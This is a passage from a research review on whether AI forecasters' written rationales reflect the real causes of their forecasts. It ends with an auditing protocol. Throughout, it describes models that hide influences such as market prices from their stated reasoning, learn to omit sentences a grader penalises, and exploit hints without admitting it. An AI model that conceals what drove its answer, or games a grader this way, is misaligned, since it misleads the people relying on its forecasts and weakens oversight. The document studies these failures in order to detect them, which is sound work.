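Consistency between a forecast's reasoning and its numbers is, on its own, a poor guide to accuracy. On electricity demand, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.59 out of 5 for consistency while its forecast errors were 2.85 times the benchmark's baseline. When it also searched for past events and predicted future ones, its errors fell to 1.33 times the baseline, but its consistency score also fell, to 3.20. A grader who rewarded consistency would have preferred the much worse forecasts.

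Writing out reasons first can make a model's forecast less accurate. On Amazon's share price, Gemini 3 Pro's error was 0.715 times the baseline when it gave numbers directly and 1.114 times when it had to reason first. Ahamed and colleagues call this narrative bias: the model invents a causal story for movements that are largely random. In this case, the reasoning may well have influenced the forecast and made it worse.

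They also describe the reference reasoning as causally effective, because giving it to models raised the share of forecasts that beat the baseline from about 40% to 57%. This shows that the reference texts contain useful information, some of which may be hindsight about events in the forecast period. It doesn't show that a model's own reasoning caused its forecast, which the judge doesn't test either. The judge's scores also correlate at 0.70 with those of human experts. This is good evidence that the scores measure the same quality that people's ratings do, which, on Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, is plausibility.

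*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) grades forecasts of events on a benchmark of 345 resolved questions. Its agents can search only articles from before a simulated forecast date. An agent returns an answer with a probability, its sources and a written rationale. In some versions it also draws a causal graph, in which arrows between dated events show which led to which.

After the question has resolved, another agent uses hindsight to build a reference graph. Chi and colleagues then score three things separately:

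- whether the forecast was right
- what share of the agent's sources also appear in the hindsight evidence
- how many of the five most important hindsight events appear in the agent's graph, with similar wording and a date within seven days

None of these scores includes the written rationale. Good prose therefore can't raise them, but a high reasoning score also doesn't measure the rationale a reader would receive.

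The scores are only loosely related to accuracy. Among agents that could search but drew no graph, 63.7% of the sources behind correct forecasts matched the hindsight evidence, compared with 61.5% behind incorrect ones. The gap was wider for agents that also drew a graph (62.6% compared with 48.0%), and their correct forecasts recovered slightly more of the key events than their incorrect ones (10.8% compared with 8.0%). For one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the gap in sources was reversed. Agents that drew a graph were also less accurate overall than those that only searched (64.4% compared with 68.8%).

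The references also have faults. Human annotators checked 492 of the hindsight events and accepted 68%. They rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event, and skipped the rest. Chi and colleagues present the graphs as approximate and say the score measures agreement with hindsight, not causal validity.

Even a perfect reference graph would describe what caused the event rather than what caused the agent's forecast. An agent could copy the market's 60%, list the talks, the prisoner exchange and the minister's visit that led to the signing as its reasons, and score well on all three measures. Another agent could faithfully report that an article about a rumour influenced its forecast, and lose marks because the rumour turned out not to matter.

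### Does the writing of good forecasters look different?

Graders might still be able to identify good forecasts by their style if skilled forecasters write differently from unskilled ones. Some evidence from human forecasters suggests that they do. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) studied the explanations people gave with geopolitical forecasts on the website Good Judgment Open, and financial analysts' reports forecasting company earnings. It measured features such as uncertainty, readability and emotion, and found that a model could predict forecasting skill from the language alone.

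The finding supports using text to decide whose forecasts to trust before the outcomes are known, but it is much weaker support for rewarding the same features in training. The people in the study had no reason to imitate the style of a skilled forecaster. The best of them may express more uncertainty because they have considered more ways to be wrong. A model rewarded for expressing uncertainty can learn to add "may" and "could" without considering anything, and the feature will then stop indicating skill. Even in the human data, a feature that indicates skill does not necessarily indicate that the written reasoning is faithful.

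### Training on outcomes or on market prices

A developer can avoid graders by setting *k* to zero and rewarding only the probability, but must then choose what to compare it with. Outcomes are the obvious choice, and Eternis trained its forecasters on them, but they are noisy. A forecaster who correctly gives a fair die a one-in-six chance of showing a six never gets full marks, while one who says 100% gets them a sixth of the time.

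*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) measured how much a noisy reward harms training, using arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy trained a small model separately with three rewards. When he rewarded right answers, the model reached about 75% accuracy. When he treated each problem's answer as a percentage chance and based the reward on a coin flip weighted by that chance, it reached about 65%. When he rewarded only the right format, it reached about 67.5%, so the noisy reward was slightly worse than one that carried no information about the answer.

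His attempt to train on real outcomes also failed, with the models settling on 50% for every question. He later added that his training algorithm has since turned out to encourage overconfidence when outcomes are random, and that this weakens these results. They therefore don't show that training on outcomes can't work.

Levy had more success with market prices. He took the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket, gave small Qwen models a short summary of the news on each, and rewarded them for using the right format and coming close to the current price. After training, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a mean score of −0.415 against −0.62 (higher is better). Because the scores compare forecasts with prices rather than with what later happened, a better score means better forecasting only to the extent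 that the market was right.

Let *m* be the market price. In the notation above, Levy's method replaces a reward that is highest at *p* = *q* with one that is highest at *p* = *m*. If the market price is 60% and the true chance is 40%, training on outcomes favours a forecast of 40% on average, while training on prices favours 60%. Neither reward depends on what the model writes in its reasoning, apart from the format.

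Training on prices could therefore teach a model to reproduce market prices while writing about events. It might learn that questions about ceasefires by a fixed date usually trade at around 10%, give a forecast close to that, and fill its reasoning with details of the talks and the shelling. The prompt would contain no price, so an auditor couldn't find this influence by removing one. This is an inference from the reward, as Levy didn't test what his models' reasoning left out.

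The models may also have learned how events affect the odds. A trainee who studies an experienced trader's prices can come to understand why shelling lowers the chance of a deal, and can then truthfully give the shelling as a reason. Levy's results offer a little support for this. When asked whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break down by 11 July 2025, the model answered 100% while the market was at 0.6%, because the news summary wrongly implied that the question had already resolved yes. Levy reports that incorrect summaries consistently misled all the models. A model that had only memorised typical prices wouldn't have changed its answer so much in response to the text.

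Copying prices from the summaries explains very little of the improvement. Levy found the exact price in one of 1,024 summaries and figures close to it in seven, and calculated that this could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039. An auditor could test whether a model had learned about events or about typical prices by keeping the question the same, changing the news, and checking whether the forecast changes as it should given the model's reasoning.

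### Hiding the trace from the grader

Developers who want to reward readable answers can at least hide the reasoning trace from the grader. As of September 2026, OpenAI hides the trace from automated graders. If a grader reads the trace and penalizes "the market says 60%, so I'll start there", the model can raise its score by omitting that sentence, whether or not it still starts from 60%. A grader that never sees the trace can't create that incentive directly.

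The practice protects the trace's value as evidence, but it doesn't make the trace faithful, because the reward doesn't favour traces that name every influence. In the Anthropic experiments described earlier, models learned to exploit hints and hardly ever mentioned doing so. Rewarding answers may also affect traces indirectly. The same model writes both, so a habit of leaving the market out of its answers could spread to its traces. This indirect effect is a guess about training and isn't based on findings about forecasters.

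Hiding the trace from the grader doesn't protect the delivered rationale. The grader still reads it, *kG* still rewards whatever the grader likes, and it is usually the only text the reader of a forecast receives. A model trained this way could write in its trace that it started from the market's 60%, then deliver a rationale about talks and shelling that scores better for omitting the price. Young found many models whose traces mentioned a cue that their answers left out, though he didn't test whether grading was the reason. If it was, hiding the trace would have preserved a record of the omission, but many readers can't see the trace.

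## What checks can show whether a forecast's reasons are the real ones?

An institution that buys forecasts usually receives a number and a rationale, but training may have taught the model to omit the forecast's main cause from the rationale. The institution can check the rationale by having the model show its arithmetic, rerunning the forecast with a changed prompt, or asking related questions. These checks catch different problems and vary a lot in cost.

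### Making the model show its arithmetic

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditForecast, a system that makes an agent build its forecast in recorded steps. The agent first looks for a suitable quantitative model, such as a formula for the chance that a share price passes a given level, then collects its inputs and calculates a base probability. Next, it lists factors the model doesn't cover, merges or drops any that overlap, and gives each remaining factor a multiplier, above 1 if it favours yes and below 1 if it favours no.

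The multipliers apply to the odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. Under Bayes' rule, the right multiplier is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't. Suppose the base probability of a ceasefire is 0.30, the talks get a multiplier of 2, and the prisoner exchange gets 1.5. The starting odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying them by 2 and 1.5 gives odds of 1.29, so the forecast probability is 1.29/2.29, or 0.56.

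This multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. If the governments agreed to the prisoner exchange at those same talks, multiplying by both factors partly counts the same news twice. The forecast based on the talks alone would be 0.46.

Cao and colleagues compared AuditForecast with an ordinary agent that searches, reasons in prose and then states a probability. The questions resolved in April and May 2026. The table gives Brier scores.

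| Model and market | Search and reason | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.123 |
| GPT-5.4, Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.087 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Polymarket | 0.139 | 0.149 | 0.127 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Kalshi | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Polymarket | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.142 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kalshi | 0.170 | 0.117 | 0.128 |

AuditForecast improved on the ordinary agent in all six rows. It beat the market in four of them, but the ordinary agent also beat the market in those four, so the claim that the structure enables models to beat the market is overstated.

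Much of AuditForecast's accuracy comes from the base probability. On 369 Polymarket questions about whether a value would pass a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and adding the factors improved the score only to 0.094. There is no comparable formula for the probability of a ceasefire, and the paper reports separate scores only for stocks, cryptocurrency, finance, entertainment and sports. On Polymarket's sports questions, GPT-5.4 with AuditForecast scored 0.252, about the same as answering 50% every time.

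The main benefit for an auditor is that the forecast has to follow arithmetically from the listed factors. A reader can recompute the 0.56. In the New York election example, an agent calculated that turnout would pass 1.3 million and then lowered its forecast to 25%. With this method, it would have to list a factor that lowers the odds.

But nothing constrains the model's choice of factors. Suppose seeing the market's 60% has shifted its forecast to match. Getting there from 0.30 takes factors that multiply to 3.5, so the model gives the talks 2 and the prisoner exchange 1.75. Its report then reaches 60% by correct arithmetic without mentioning the market price, and a reader couldn't show that the 1.75 should have been 1.5.

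A model can also adjust the base probability. For questions about share-price ranges, GPT-5.4 used the same kind of formula 91.8% of the time, but took its volatility estimate from different sources. In a hypothetical example, a share trades at 100 with no expected drift, and its annual volatility could reasonably be estimated at 20% or 30%. The chance that it ends the month above 105 is about 19% at the lower estimate and about 27% at the higher one.

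Cao and colleagues had a language model compare the factors with what happened later. The model rated 73% of the directions as correct and 66% of the sizes as well calibrated, and it rated many more factors as overstated than understated. This measures the quality of the factors but doesn't show whether they produced the forecast. The comparison also showed that only about half of the stock forecasts that resolved on 22 April listed news of an Iran ceasefire as a factor, although that news drove a broad market rally in April and the agent's search summaries often mentioned it. News that the agent has read but not listed could still affect the sizes of the other factors.

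An auditor can look for fitted factors by removing evidence. If the prisoner exchange really contributed a factor of 1.5, deleting the article about it should lower the forecast from 56% to 46% and leave the factor for the talks at 2. If the factor for the talks instead rises to 3 and the forecast stays at 56%, the model is probably fitting the factors to the forecast.

On 142 Polymarket questions, AuditForecast was more accurate and cost less per question than each of three "deep research" agents, which browse widely and write long reports.

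### How many runs does an input test need?

Removing or replacing an input is still the most direct check, and its main cost is the number of runs.

Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the forecast between runs of the same prompt, and *d* the smallest shift the auditor wants to detect. With *n* runs of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). For an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of *d*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no shift, *d* has to be about 2.8 standard errors. That gives a simple rule:

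*n* ≈ 16(*σ*/*d*)².

If the ceasefire forecast varies by six points between runs and the auditor wants to detect a five-point shift, *n* is 16 × (6/5)², or about 23 runs with the price and 23 without. Five runs of each version are enough to detect an eleven-point shift, while detecting a two-point shift takes 144 of each. With three runs of each version, the auditor would detect a true five-point shift about one time in six.

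The auditor first has to estimate *σ*, for example by running the unaltered prompt ten times. An estimate from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, which puts the required number of runs off by about half, so it is safer to round that number up.

When the model recommends an option about half the time, the rule for recommendations becomes *n* ≈ 4/*d*², where *d* is the gap written as a fraction. Detecting a 24-point gap between two ministries takes about 70 memos for each, and detecting a 10-point gap takes 400. The four-point difference in estimates from the earlier example needs only 36.

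Testing many inputs also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% risk, an auditor who tests five articles, the market price and the user's identity has up to a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping the overall risk at 5% raises the 16 in the rule to about 25, so each version needs 36 runs, and eight versions, including the original, need 288. The auditor can reduce the number of runs by testing only a few inputs, such as the price, the requester's identity and the article cited as decisive in the rationale.

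If the forecaster does its own research, each test run repeats the whole search. Replaying stored search results avoids this repetition and reduces noise, but it hides any influence the input had on what the forecaster chose to look for. Input tests also can't remove what a model learned in training, and they miss an input's influence when the same information appears elsewhere in the prompt.

### Can a reader use the rationale to predict the model?

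An auditor can also adapt the prediction test that Mayne and colleagues used, which measures how much an explanation helps someone predict a model's other answers. In the ceasefire case, a colleague might read the rationale and guess what the model would forecast if the market price were 30%. The rationale cites only articles, so she guesses 52%. If the model's forecasts at that price average 38%, the rationale has left out something important.

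Reasoning written before an answer helps predict a model's other answers much more than a justification written afterward. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three small models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted their answers to a different question on the same passage, with and without an explanation of the original answer. Seeing the reasoning written before the answer raised GPT-5-mini's exact-match rate by 18 to 24 percentage points, while seeing a justification written afterward raised it by only 3 to 4.5 points.

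The result isn't encouraging for readers of a forecast, because the rationale they receive is closer to the justification. A plain template that quoted the sentence with the most measured influence on the answer added 10 to 17 points, while a more fluent summary of the influential text, written by a language model, added only about 2.

The large gain from step-by-step reasoning is only partly evidence that the reasoning describes the model. Llama-3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from information about the passage. In one printed example, the new question is when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning almost gives away the answer because it includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention that office.

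A forecasting rationale might also describe the conflict so well that it helps the reader guess what any competent forecaster would predict, even if the facts it cites didn't influence this one. To control for this, an auditor can follow Mayne and colleagues and compare the rationale with one from another model that gave the same forecast.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) replaces the reader with a trained predictor, which starts as a copy of the model under study. Given one prompt, trace and answer, it predicts how often the model would repeat the answer, and how much removing each part of the prompt would change it. To create the training data, the researchers ran the model ten times on each prompt and ten times on each version with a part removed. They kept only prompts where the same answer appeared in at least 70% of the original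 runs.

For Qwen3.5-2B, the trained predictor's ranking of how much each part mattered correlated at 0.65 with the measured effects, compared with 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.42 for GPT-5.4 when they read the same traces. The predictor also used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated compute, which makes it attractive for screening thousands of outputs, though training it requires many extra runs.

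However, the predictor's success is little evidence of whether the trace is faithful. On OLMo-3-7B-Think, the other model Levy and colleagues studied, the correlation for predicting which parts of the prompt mattered was 0.723 with the trace and 0.714 without it. The predictor mostly learned which parts of a prompt tend to matter, given the answer. Removing the trace substantially hurt only the prediction of repeated answers, where the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.32, although Levy and colleagues say it substantially hurt both tasks.

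The predictor also needed further training to do well on a new dataset, and none of the data involved forecasts of world events. An institution that buys forecasts from a closed model can't copy the model to build such a predictor, so having a colleague test the model with a few changed questions is more practical.

### Do related forecasts fit together?

Some checks can be run without knowing the outcome or reading the model's reasons. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models sets of logically related questions and tested the answers against ten rules. One rule is the earlier check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Another is that the probability that talks resume, multiplied by the probability of a ceasefire if they do, must equal the probability that both happen. A model that gives 70%, 65%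 and 35% for these contradicts itself, because 70% of 65% is about 46%, not 35%.

They measured a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event *x* and its opposite, with forecasts *a* and *b*, this is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

The two forecasts in each pair should add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110%, which gives a violation score of 0.01, the threshold for failing the check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also ten points off, but their score is 0.057 because the same error counts for more near 0% or 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on more than half of the pairs.

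On questions from forecasting sites, forecasters that violated the rule about talks and ceasefires more tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 between violations and Brier scores. For the simpler check on opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions written from news articles. Paleka and colleagues then adjusted forecasts to make them more consistent. This reduced violations of the rules they adjusted for, but it didn't reliably improve consistency on the other rules or accuracy.

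Consistency checks compare a model's forecasts with one another and don't test the reasons, so passing them doesn't establish faithfulness. A model that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. A model that copies 60% from the market for a ceasefire and 40% for no ceasefire passes the check on opposites, even if both rationales discuss only the shelling. Inconsistency is more informative, because when a question's wording changes the forecast, the rationale will almost certainly not mention it.

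Conditional questions can also test a particular stated reason. Suppose the rationale says the forecast depends on the talks. The auditor asks for the chance that the talks succeed, and for the chance of a ceasefire if they succeed and if they fail. Answers of 64%, 70% and 20% fit the original forecast of 52%, since 0.64 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.20 = 0.52. If the model gives 52% whether the talks succeed or fail, its claim that they matter is hard to believe. But a model could give sensible conditional answers without having used them for the original forecast, so passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. The test needs only a few extra questions, repeated enough times to average out the noise.

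### Training models to admit influences

Developers can also train models to name what influenced them. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) taught models to acknowledge cues such as a professor's opinion. They then trained the models further on tasks that rewarded following misleading cues not used in the first stage. A blog post from Scale AI, the company behind the research, reports that transparency rose from 11% to 94% (Siegel, 2025, *Beyond the Black Box*).

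In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) turn the prediction test into a training method. They add a cue to a question, and a second model reads the first model's trace and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to state the cue's influence. Training then favours traces that lead to correct predictions.

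Unlike a grader told to prefer disclosure, this method also penalises false admissions, because the reward depends on what the model does when the cue is absent. On one set of logic questions, the second model went from detecting 12% of influenced answers to detecting 87%, and it wrongly flagged less than 3% of the others.

The gains hold for unfamiliar cues, within limits. Hase and Potts trained on six cues and tested on six others. Their score was the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers detected and the share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared. For Qwen3-235B, it rose from 35% to 70% on the unfamiliar cues.

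It rose only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against an option, such as a comment marking the option as incorrect, even when training had included those cues. It is unclear which result applies to forecasts, because evidence against a ceasefire is also evidence for no ceasefire. Training on cues also didn't help readers predict the model's answers to more varied changes in the question. When Hase and Potts trained directly on such changes, accuracy rose by about two points.

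In one variation, the researchers left the cue out of the original prompt and added it only to the changed question. The model couldn't tell which cue the test would use, and its traces discussed cues more or less at random. A forecasting prompt with forty search results might cause a similar problem, since the model can't discuss everything that could have affected its answer. These experiments all used tasks with fixed answer options, and none involved forecasting.

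An institution that can't train its supplier's model can still use the prompt to tell the model how its reasoning will be tested. Hase and Potts told Qwen3-235B that another model would use Qwen's reasoning to predict Qwen's answer to a changed question. This raised the score on that test by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early version of another approach, training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. The report is separate from the answer, and training rewards an honest report even if the answer was deceptive, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* explains. A forecaster that uses a market price breaks no rule unless the prompt forbids it. Confessions would therefore be better suited to revealing the use of a forbidden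 input, such as the price or knowledge of the outcome, than to revealing that a model left a permitted input out of its stated reasons.

### A protocol for forecasts and memos

The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Most of the evidence comes from forecasts or exam-style questions, and the steps are largely untested on policy memos.

| Step | What the institution does | Evidence so far |
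|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the inputs | Obtain the full prompt, search results, earlier forecasts and, if possible, the trace | Researchers have replayed stored searches successfully |
| 2. Require structure | Ask for a base probability and factors, with separate entries for any price or earlier forecast; for memos, ask for options, estimates and weights | Tested for accuracy on market questions, not for faithfulness |
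| 3. Announce the test | State in the prompt that someone will use the reasons to predict the answer to a changed version | Tested on exam questions |
| 4. Check the text | Recompute the arithmetic and compare cited facts with the sources | Finds factual errors and mismatched numbers, but not hidden causes |
| 5. Ask related questions | Reverse the question and ask for forecasts conditional on the main reason | Tested as a sign of accuracy in 2024 models, not of faithfulness |
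| 6. Predict a change | Have a colleague use the rationale to predict the result of step 7 | Tested on reading, exam and decision tasks, not on forecasts |
| 7. Change the inputs | Remove or replace the price, the main article or the requester's identity, and rerun | Tested on forecasts with articles and prices; the matched-memo test is untried |

An institution could apply the first five steps to everything it receives and save the last two for forecasts that will affect a decision. Testing the price, the main article and the requester's identity requires three altered versions plus the original, which at 23 runs each is 92 runs for one forecast.

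If removing the market price from the prompt changes the forecast, and the rationale doesn't mention the price, the forecast may still be good, but the institution shouldn't average it with the market price as if they were independent. If an estimate in a memo changes with the requester's identity, the institution should ask for the memo again without naming a requester and compare the new estimate with the earlier ones before using any of them.
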